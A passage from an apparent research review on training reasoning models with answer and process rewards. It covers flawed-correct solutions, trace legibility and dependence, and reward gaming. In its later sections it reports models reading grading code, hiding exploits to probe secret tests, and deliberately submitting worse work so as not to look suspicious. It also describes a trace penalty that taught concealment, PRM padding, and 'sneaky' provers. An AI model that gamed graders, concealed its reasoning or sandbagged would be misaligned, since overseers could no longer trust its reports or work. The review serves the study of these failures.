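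The proof also doesn't depend on what "sound" means. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues replace sound and unsound traces with long and short ones, and use the same argument to explain why solutions grow longer during RLVR. Final-answer rewards favour any property that goes along with right answers, not only soundness.

### Where the pressure stops

The theorem treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, but training can change both. A policy can raise its reward by writing sound traces more often or by getting better at reaching right answers from unsound ones. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall as training removes false associations.

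Their own training run suggests otherwise for some problems. They repeated the 32-billion-parameter model's training and used the judge to check its solutions throughout. Sound traces became more common from the start, and CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME rose within the first 20 steps. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training problems correctly nearly every time. But for a typical problem in this group, the judge rated only about 70% of the traces with correct answers as sound.

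If nearly every answer is right and 30% of the traces are unsound, the unsound traces must also reach the right answer nearly every time, so $\beta$ is close to 1 on those problems. GRPO can't correct the flaws, because a group in which every answer is right gives it no difference in reward to learn from. The judge may have wrongly marked some of the 30% as unsound, but any real flaws will stay unless the reward changes or training on other problems happens to remove them.

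The flawed traces may still have improved during RLVR. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on traces from different stages of RLVR and tested the resulting models on the AIME. Traces from later stages produced better models, and training on the finished model's traces nearly reproduced its single-attempt accuracy. This was true even when the judge had found errors in the traces. Perhaps the remaining errors were mostly minor, or a trace can teach a useful approach even if it contains a mistake.

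### How common are flawed-correct solutions?

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) start from essentially the same equation for the average reward as Wen and colleagues but emphasise the second term, $(1-p)\beta$, the reward from unsound traces. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, examine 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.28% of those with right answers. One such solution looks for a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest. The scale would tip even if every coin were genuine, so tipping doesn't reveal a counterfeit, but the final answer of two weighings is correct.

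Their own figures are more encouraging than their claim that RLVR doesn't reliably improve reasoning. After ordinary GRPO with final-answer rewards, Claude found flaws in only 8% of the model's correct answers on test problems. The two figures come from different sets of solutions, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of training. Still, it fits the theorem and is hard to reconcile with the idea that answer rewards mainly teach lucky guessing.

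People reading harder problems found far more flaws. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students grade solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with final-answer rewards. Three annotators reviewed each label in turn. The results for the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof were:

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
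|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%. Guo and colleagues write in their text that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning traces are flawed, but in their table 57.7% is the share of sound traces, which leaves about 42% flawed.

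The strict standard required every step to follow from the ones before, and spotting a pattern without proving it counted as a guess. Many olympiad problems have answers that are fairly easy to guess but hard to prove, which may be why none of the 13 correct olympiad answers passed. Guo and colleagues blame final-answer rewards, but they did not grade the same models before RLVR or compare them with models trained another way. Their results show that such rewards can leave many flaws in place, but not that the rewards caused them.

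### What the flaws look like

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with final-answer rewards and sorted the flaws in its solutions into six types. Four annotators reviewed the solutions.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
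| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing x = 1003 after steps that don't lead there | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the size of x matters | 15 |

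These flaws differ a lot in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for an unchecked division, while a miracle step means the written reasoning didn't produce the answer. A single flaw rate combines both, which is one reason rates from different studies are hard to compare.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model list its 64 most likely answers to each problem without any reasoning. The list included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. On the AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The model therefore often has some access to the answer before it reasons, possibly because it saw the problem during pre-training. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation a correlation, and they can't rule out other shortcuts.

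Larger models made fewer such errors but still made some. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 29 right, four of them with flawed reasoning. The smaller o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers picked problems prone to flawed solutions.

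### Filtering out flawed solutions

The simplest remedy is to keep flawed-correct solutions out of the training update. Ye and colleagues do this with a PRM:

1. Sample more solutions to a problem than training needs, such as 16 when it needs eight.
2. Average the PRM's step scores for each solution, with a penalty for solutions that have a single step or too many.
3. Separate right answers from wrong ones, and keep as equal a number of each as possible.
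4. Among right answers, keep the solutions with the highest averages. Among wrong answers, keep those with the lowest averages or, in another version, a random selection.
5. Train on the remaining solutions with GRPO and the usual final-answer reward.

If 12 of the 16 answers are right, the filter keeps the four wrong solutions and the four right ones with the highest step scores, and discards the other eight. The filter uses the PRM's scores only to select solutions, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit them than if they were part of the reward.

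In the 2,000 solutions that Claude examined, discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After filtering by score, flawed solutions would still make up about 18% of the remaining right answers, down from 26%.

Training with the filter had a similarly modest effect. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for ordinary GRPO and 47.3% when the researchers added the PRM's scores to the reward. On test problems, 6% of right answers came with flawed reasoning, instead of 8%.

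### Rewarding the whole solution

Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with one based on rubrics. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of flaw, and to score sample solutions against it from 0 to 10. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to predict these scores and used its predictions as the reward. To compare the two rewards, they trained the same base model once with each, for 200 steps on the same 9,000 problems.

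With 1,024 attempts, the model trained on final answers produced a right answer with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, or eight of 30. The rubric-trained model did so for 62.6%, or about 19. Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for small slips.

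This improvement is much larger than the filter's, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the grader's training examples, and judged whether the final solutions were sound. The policy may partly have learned to produce solutions that Gemini rates highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human experts' and found good agreement (F1 of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, so the improvement may come more from having a strong teacher than from the rubrics.

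The small grader was also less reliable than Gemini. Its F1 for detecting flawed-correct solutions was 0.693, and 17.6% of the solutions it scored a perfect 10 were flawed. Graders can have the same problem as the policies they train. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that training graders only on the correctness of their verdicts made their reasons agree less with people's.

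## Which training keeps reasoning readable and tied to the answer?

A sound trace is of little use to an overseer if they can't follow it or if the model settled on its answer before writing it. Final-answer rewards don't reliably prevent either problem. Training small models to imitate a few clear traces before reinforcement learning helps a lot with both. Rewarding properties of the trace can also help, but it can teach a model what to leave out of the trace.

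### Three properties of a trace

Three properties of a reasoning trace matter here. A trace is legible if a reader can follow it. It is sufficient if a reader could work out the model's answer from the trace alone. It is causally important if the model's answer depends on it, so that cutting the trace short would change the answer. The examples below show that a trace can have some of these properties and lack others, though people often assume they occur together.

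| Trace | Legible | Sufficient | Causally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restatement of a puzzle's rules, with no working | Yes | No | No |
| A full derivation of an answer the model had memorised | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complete working that keeps switching between two languages | To few readers | Yes | Yes |
| Private shorthand that the model relies on | No | No | Yes |

None of these properties guarantees that the reasoning is sound. In the face-mask solution, "6 masks a day" and "6 × 2" lead to 12 even if someone deletes the 12, and the model may well have needed those lines to get there. The solution is still unsound because its sentence about two days in a day is false.

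### R1-Zero and its repair

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first having it imitate reasoning traces. The model became very accurate, but its traces were hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace, probably because its pre-training text was mostly in those languages. Neither of its rewards depended on clarity, so training did not favor clearer traces.

The researchers then built DeepSeek-R1, starting from a small set of readable traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they made these traces as follows:

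1. Sample several R1-Zero solutions to each of thousands of problems.
2. Keep those with right answers and a readable format, and discard repetitive or mixed-language ones.
3. Have people rewrite some traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. Have a language model rewrite more traces in that style, then have people check the results.

They fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these traces and resumed reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each stage on two competitions and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

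| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| After imitating readable traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| After more reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| After a larger round of imitation | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 |

Accuracy in mathematics fell sharply at first, which the researchers attribute to the small number of traces. It recovered fully on the AIME but stayed nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. The later stages also trained the model on writing, general questions and safety, so making the reasoning readable may not account for the whole gap.

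When reinforcement learning resumed, the researchers also added a reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

A separate test applied the language-consistency reward to a 7-billion-parameter model that also mixed languages. Without the reward, the model's traces became steadily less consistent in language during training. With it, consistency held steady, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and coding was slightly worse. The reward is an easy fix for language mixing, but it checks only which language the words are in, so confused reasoning written entirely in English would still get full marks.

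The researchers say their motives were mainly about the product. Users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like someone thinking in the first person, so DeepSeek-R1's traces use "I" more often than R1-Zero's did. The researchers also warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, since it reflects design choices. A friendly style isn't evidence that the model used the reasoning in the trace to reach its answer.

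### Measuring dependence and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues measure the other two properties directly. For causal importance, they cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model then gives to its original answer after seeing the question and the first $k$ tokens of a $T$-token trace. The score is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big)$$

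where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they are completely different.

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 5% until halfway through the trace and 95% from then on. The divergence is about 0.71 in the first half and zero in the second, so the score is about 0.36. If the probability is 95% from the start, the score is zero, and the trace made no difference to the answer.

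The score also depends on when the answer becomes clear. If the same jump comes a tenth of the way through and the model spends the rest of the trace checking its work, the score is only 0.07. A low score can therefore mean either that the trace had no effect on the answer or that its effect came early.

For sufficiency, Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone:

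$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(q,t')=\hat y(t')\}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t'$ is the trace without its answer, and $\hat y$ is the second model's answer. If the two answers agree, the trace is sufficient. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, because a trace can pass with steps missing. A low score is more informative, because it means even a capable model got little from the trace.

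### Forty tasks under final-answer rewards

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, using GRPO with final-answer rewards. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored problems that includes geometry, ciphers, sorting and number puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

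Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Tasks where the model's traces were clear before training tended to have clear traces afterward, so final-answer training mostly preserved the way the model already wrote its reasoning.

The likely reason is that the model didn't need the trace. The researchers trained it again on the same tasks, this time making it answer immediately. Where both scores had ended below 0.15, answering immediately was about five points more accurate on average than reasoning first. Where at least one score had ended higher, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate.

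A trace that doesn't affect the answer doesn't affect the reward, so nothing stops it from degrading. In its trace for a four-by-four sudoku, the trained model only restated the rules and wrote that it would work out the missing numbers. By the end of one training run on futoshiki, another number puzzle, the trace had shrunk to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in the prompt.

These tasks may make the problem look worse than it is for mathematics. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the 50-point pattern in one set of tasks is not a general threshold. Harder problems presumably force the model to work through them in writing.

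The trace they print from the end of that run also shows that these measures can miss wrong reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le 3-|x|$, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area also happens to be 4.5. A reader could easily get the answer from this trace, even though its reasoning is wrong.

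The results for other models suggest that size matters. At 1.5 billion parameters, scores on both measures were low for most tasks by the end of training. At 7 billion, traces were sufficient on more tasks, although their causal importance stayed near zero on some. The experiments didn't include larger models, so they can't show whether the traces of much larger models would decay on tasks that are easy for them.

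### A few good traces first

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write clear solutions, as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on these solutions without the final answers, then trained it with final-answer rewards as before. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

| Traces imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
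|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two traces made a clear difference, and most of the benefit came from the first 64. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no imitation to between 50% and 63% with more traces. So the model may have ignored its reasoning at first because it couldn't reason usefully about these tasks. The traces gave it a method, and final-answer rewards then reinforced the method because it worked.

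It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from good reasoning rather than good layout. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

| Training before GRPO | Problems solved after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| GSM8K's human solutions | 60.71% |
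| Eight three-line traces with correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight three-line traces with wrong sums | 69.30% |

One of the wrong traces contains the equation 655 + 115 = 26. That trace can't have taught the model arithmetic, but it shows where the reasoning goes and how to present the answer. A model trained with GRPO and no imitation produced poorly formatted traces. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of reasoning from imitation and its substance from reinforcement learning.

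The eight-point advantage of training on wrong sums over correct ones probably reflects variation between runs. The more reliable finding is that the quality of the imitated reasoning hardly affected accuracy on school problems. Across 360 ways of corrupting the human solutions, no model ended more than 1.83 points below the one trained on the originals. But the study doesn't measure whether models that started from bad examples ended up with traces that were sufficient or causally important, so someone who wants traces for oversight still has good reason to start from clear ones.

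### Rewarding the properties directly

A developer without good traces can put the measures into the reward. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues used

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

and got the best trade-off with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1. Rewarding either property generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same as with final-answer rewards alone. The extra rewards carry no new information about the task, however, so they didn't reliably help accuracy where the model started near zero.

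A model can earn a sufficiency reward by copying the question into the trace, which makes the trace self-contained. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before scoring, and sufficiency had still improved.

The causal importance reward also has a loophole, and one of the printed traces shows how it could work. The task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The trace lists dozens of three-digit numbers with no visible source, then gives 557 as the answer. If the model doesn't settle on 557 until it writes that line, the trace scores well, because cutting it off anywhere earlier would change the answer. The measure therefore can't distinguish a derived answer from an arbitrary one given only at the end.

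### Training for a weaker reader

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier approach that rewarded solutions a weaker model could check. It was meant to solve a problem that appeared when the researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only right answers. The model's solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

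The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. People were slower and less accurate at judging solutions the model wrote after training than those it wrote before, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. The time limit exaggerates the effect of length, since even a clear solution can take more than 45 seconds to read if it is long.

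Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two parts:

1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using samples from the original prover and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it should write right solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

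In the version that worked best, any solution that the verifier scored below average earned −1. For the rest, with $v$ for how far the score was above average, the reward was

| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | $+v$ | $-v$ |
| Sneaky | $-v$ | $+v$ |

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, because each new verifier has to learn to reject the tricks that fooled the last one. The verifier learns only from final answers, so nobody has to label steps or define what makes a solution clear.

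Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved many more problems than before training, and its solutions were about as easy to check. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The method worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A verifier as capable as the prover doesn't need the steps spelled out, so rewarding the prover for convincing it doesn't train the prover to write solutions that people can follow.

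A model can avoid the tax by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate, checkable solution. This suits a user who only wants to know whether the answer is right. It is worse for oversight, because the model writes the explanation after it has its answer, so the answer may not have depended on the text that people read.

### What helps people find mistakes

Most of these measures use a language model as the reader, and people may need something different. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 participants on six ways of laying out a solution. GPT-5 generated all the solutions from different prompts, so the study compares formats, not training methods. The researchers planted one error in some solutions and asked participants to find it. A false alarm means a participant reported an error in a correct solution.

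| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the planted error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

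The format participants liked best was among the worst for finding errors. Plain reasoning was best on both measures of checking, and participants also rated it easiest to understand. Training models on the traces people like best could therefore make their traces harder to check.

The sample is small. Each participant judged one solution in each format, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% could come from two and five people out of 26. The gap between plain reasoning and planning in finding errors is large enough to take more seriously. The test was harder for the template format than for either of these, because its planted errors included factual ones, which the researchers could not insert cleanly into most other formats.

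The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps. R1-Zero's traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. A plan or a list of smaller questions might help readers find their place in traces that long, but Lim and colleagues didn't test that.

### When grading the trace changes only what it discloses

The main objection to grading traces at all is that a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an example from Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. The model then discussed its shortcuts less openly but did not necessarily take fewer.

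Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, and mentioning it in the trace reduces that reward by 0.5. The model then earns more by using the shortcut without mentioning it.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take the shortcut and mention it | 0.5 |
| Take the shortcut silently | 1 |
| Try the task honestly and fail | 0 |

When the penalty applies only if the model mentions the shortcut, the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and still earns the least by attempting the task honestly. To discourage the shortcut itself, the penalty would have to apply whether or not the model mentioned it, which requires detecting shortcuts from the model's actions or its finished work.

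Grading a proof for validity creates a different incentive from penalising what a model admits in its trace. A model loses marks for guessing a step even if it deletes the admission, because the step is still unjustified. If the grader requires a complete argument, the model has to supply the missing step or get a false one past the grader. Google's result is therefore strong evidence against penalising admissions in the trace, but much weaker evidence against grading the mathematics.

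Some of the problem carries over to grading the steps. A grader that checks for false statements but not missing ones rewards a model for saying less. As Uesato and colleagues warned, approving the steps doesn't show that the model used them. Grading can therefore make a trace logically sound, readable and sufficient to support the answer without changing how much the answer depends on it.

A single training run can also use both kinds of grading. In the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, a helpfulness reward was based only on the summary after the trace, to interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety reward covered the whole response, including the trace. The safety reward is closer to Google's accident, because a model can satisfy it by keeping a harmful thought out of the trace as well as by not acting on it. None of these studies tests whether grading a model's mathematics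 also makes the model less candid about its intentions elsewhere.

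## How do models game each kind of reward?

A final-answer reward gives credit for any correct answer, however the model reached it. Models trained against a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step, have quickly learned to write text that it overrates. Imitating traces involves no reward to game, but the model copies any mistakes that the filter left in the data. In experiments so far, PRM gaming has ruined training runs the fastest, and the most effective remedies keep checking step scores against final answers.

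### Right answers by other means

Final-answer rewards encourage guessing whenever a guess is more likely to be right than the model's attempt to work out the answer. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gets it right 15% of the time by working it out, while a random guess is right 25% of the time. If the model guesses in half of its samples, the average reward is 0.20, so guesses get positive credit on average and attempts to work out the answer get negative credit. Asking for a whole number from 0 to 999 nearly removes this incentive, which is one reason competition problems suit RLVR.

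Recall is harder to prevent by design, because a remembered answer matches the key as well as a derived one does. The "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found were most common on problems where the model already had some access to the answer.

The matcher can also be wrong. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, the rule-based checker rejected some correct responses but accepted no incorrect ones. Wrongly rejecting an answer wastes training signal but gives a policy little to exploit. However, the comparison used a fixed set of responses, which may not include those a policy would find after thousands of updates against the matcher.

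Rewarding correct answers can also harm training. Cheng and colleagues found that long, highly repetitive solutions that the verifier marked correct could make training collapse within five updates. This is probably because a final-answer reward gives every token the same credit, so if a solution repeats itself for thousands of tokens, the reward reinforces all of that repetition.

In programming, the grader is often a script or a set of tests that the model may be able to access. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct labels without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a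 worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues also measured this behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. On tasks designed to reveal whether models focus on the grader, the models searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples. Between 39% and 42% of transcripts ended in an action aimed at the grader. These rates are high partly because of the choice of tasks, so they don't show how often ordinary RLVR rewards cheating.

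### Padding a solution for a PRM

A policy can game a PRM without access to files or answers. If training adds up the step scores, ten trivial steps at 0.9 each earn 9.0, while three useful steps at 0.9 each earn only 2.7. The policy can therefore more than triple its reward with trivial steps such as restating the question, announcing a plan and checking that 2 + 2 = 4.

Cheng and colleagues show how this happens in a real nine-step solution. The first three steps contain only thinking about the problem, and the other six contain the attempt to solve it. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The table shows each step's credit, before subtracting a baseline, when training sums the scores and when it uses a softened minimum.

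| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
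| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards makes the thinking steps more likely and every solving step less likely, including step 4, which the PRM scored highly. The policy soon learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problem.

The soft minimum comes from rescaling each score before adding them up:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

Low scores get more weight, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step. Even at the fairly mild $T=1$ used in the table, every step now gets negative credit, and step 5, the first wrong one, gets the most.

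Padding no longer raises the reward, because ten steps at 0.9 and three steps at 0.9 both have a minimum of 0.9. But adding a step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a very short solution is safer than a long one. Cheng and colleagues saw policies that wrote a single step, or none at all. They countered the single-step solutions by computing the baseline per token.

With these changes, training on step scores alone performed about as well as training on verified answers, with 30% as many updates. The best model still needed verified answers for a tenth of its training, so using the minimum slows gaming but doesn't end it.

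### Tying step scores to the answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, take a different approach, which they call conditional reward modelling. Their reward model estimates $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ is where the solution goes irrecoverably wrong, given that it was still on track before. The reward for the step is

$$r_t=\log(1-h_t)$$

Adding these rewards gives the logarithm of a probability:

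$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)=\log P(\text{the final answer is right})$$

No step can earn more than zero, so padding can't raise the total. With $h_t=0.1$ at every step, ten steps earn a total of −1.05 and three steps earn −0.32. If the model correctly assigns no risk to a trivial step, that step earns zero and adding it doesn't change the total.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different reward models. With both an ordinary PRM and a variant trained to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The policies had learned to write long, repetitive text, and a measure of repetition neared its maximum. Training with the conditional reward model stayed stable. The table averages their accuracy figures over six mathematics benchmarks.

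| Reward | Without verified answers | With verified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verified answers only | | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | |
| Minimum step score | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The minimum did reasonably well in this independent test, scoring well above the ordinary PRM and slightly below verified answers. The conditional model did better than all three. However, about two thirds of its lead over verified answers comes from six extra problems on two AIME exams with 30 questions each. On the 2024 exam, adding verified answers to the conditional model led to three fewer solved problems, which suggests that these results are noisy.

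The method also needs answer labels before reinforcement learning begins, because the reward model trains on solutions marked right or wrong, and the first wrong step is identified in each wrong solution. Without those step locations, the reward model picked a correct solution 47.0% of the time from eight samples but only 38.2% from 128. More samples gave it more chances to pick a wrong solution that it scored too highly, so selecting among samples was enough to expose its errors. Locating the first wrong step in a tenth of the available cases raised accuracy with 128 samples to 47.6%, and locating it in all of them raised accuracy to 56.6%.

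The guarantee against padding does not ensure sound reasoning. Conditional reward modelling treats any solution with a right answer as never having gone wrong, so the face-mask solution counts as a perfect example. Because $h_t$ is still a learned estimate, a policy could also in principle find text that makes the estimate too low.

### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate*, which turns to the PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong, limits gaming by limiting when the PRM has any influence.

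This restriction matters a lot for a small model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the product of its PRM scores for every problem, its accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO. Using the product only when every answer was wrong gave 71.0%. At 7 billion parameters, using the product for every problem barely lowered accuracy, from 92.3% to 92.0%. Small policies may be more vulnerable, although the two sizes also used different training settings.

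On problems that the policy almost never solved, there was a large gap between how good its solutions looked and how often they were correct. The table shows the average scores on these problems from the PRM used in training, a separate PRM, and the answer check.

| Training | PRM used in training | Separate PRM | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| *VeriGate* | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

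Training on the product produced text that one PRM scored highly and the other didn't, which is a sign of gaming. *VeriGate* greatly reduced the gap between the two PRMs' scores but didn't increase the number of correct answers. The overrated solutions tended to be longer, with more steps and recurring stock phrases.

A model can still learn something useful from a score it games. When the researchers trained only on these hard problems, ordinary GRPO gave the model almost nothing to learn from, and the model scored 20.0% on MATH-500. It scored 36.4% when trained on the product and 35.0% with *VeriGate*. *VeriGate* tied or beat the product on four of the other five benchmarks but lost to it on OlympiadBench.

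*VeriGate* proves that shifting or rescaling all the summed scores for a problem leaves the update unchanged, so a policy gains nothing from a style that inflates every solution equally. But padding inflates some solutions more than others, and *VeriGate* credits each step with the sum of its own and all later scores. If the padded ten-step solution and the three-step solution from before are in one group of wrong answers, their summed scores average about 4.2. The first six steps of the padded solution are above that average and get positive credit, while every step of the short one is below it and gets negative credit. The restriction to failed groups seems to provide more protection than the proof does.

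The gains in accuracy are also smaller than they appear from the headline figures of 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative gains. For the larger model, solving three of the 30 AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain. Its average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

### What imitation passes on

Trace imitation uses fixed training text, so the model can't search for solutions that fool a judge, but it learns whatever errors the filter missed.

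Repeated rounds can make this worse. Suppose a flawed method reaches the right answer 90% of the time and a sound one 60%, and the model starts by using the flawed method in 10% of its solutions. Each round of filtering by answer multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound solutions by 1.5, even though the flaw is never rewarded directly. If the model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, it will use the flawed method in about 46% of its solutions after five rounds.

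The effect depends on where the model starts. Uesato and colleagues took a model trained on human solutions and added expert iteration filtered by final answers. Its answer error with majority voting fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise. The model that learned from answer-filtered samples without first imitating human solutions had a trace error of 19.8%. Starting with good examples seems to limit how much flawed reasoning a model learns from answer-filtered samples, at least on school problems where flawed methods rarely reach the right answer.

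### Judging each action on its merits

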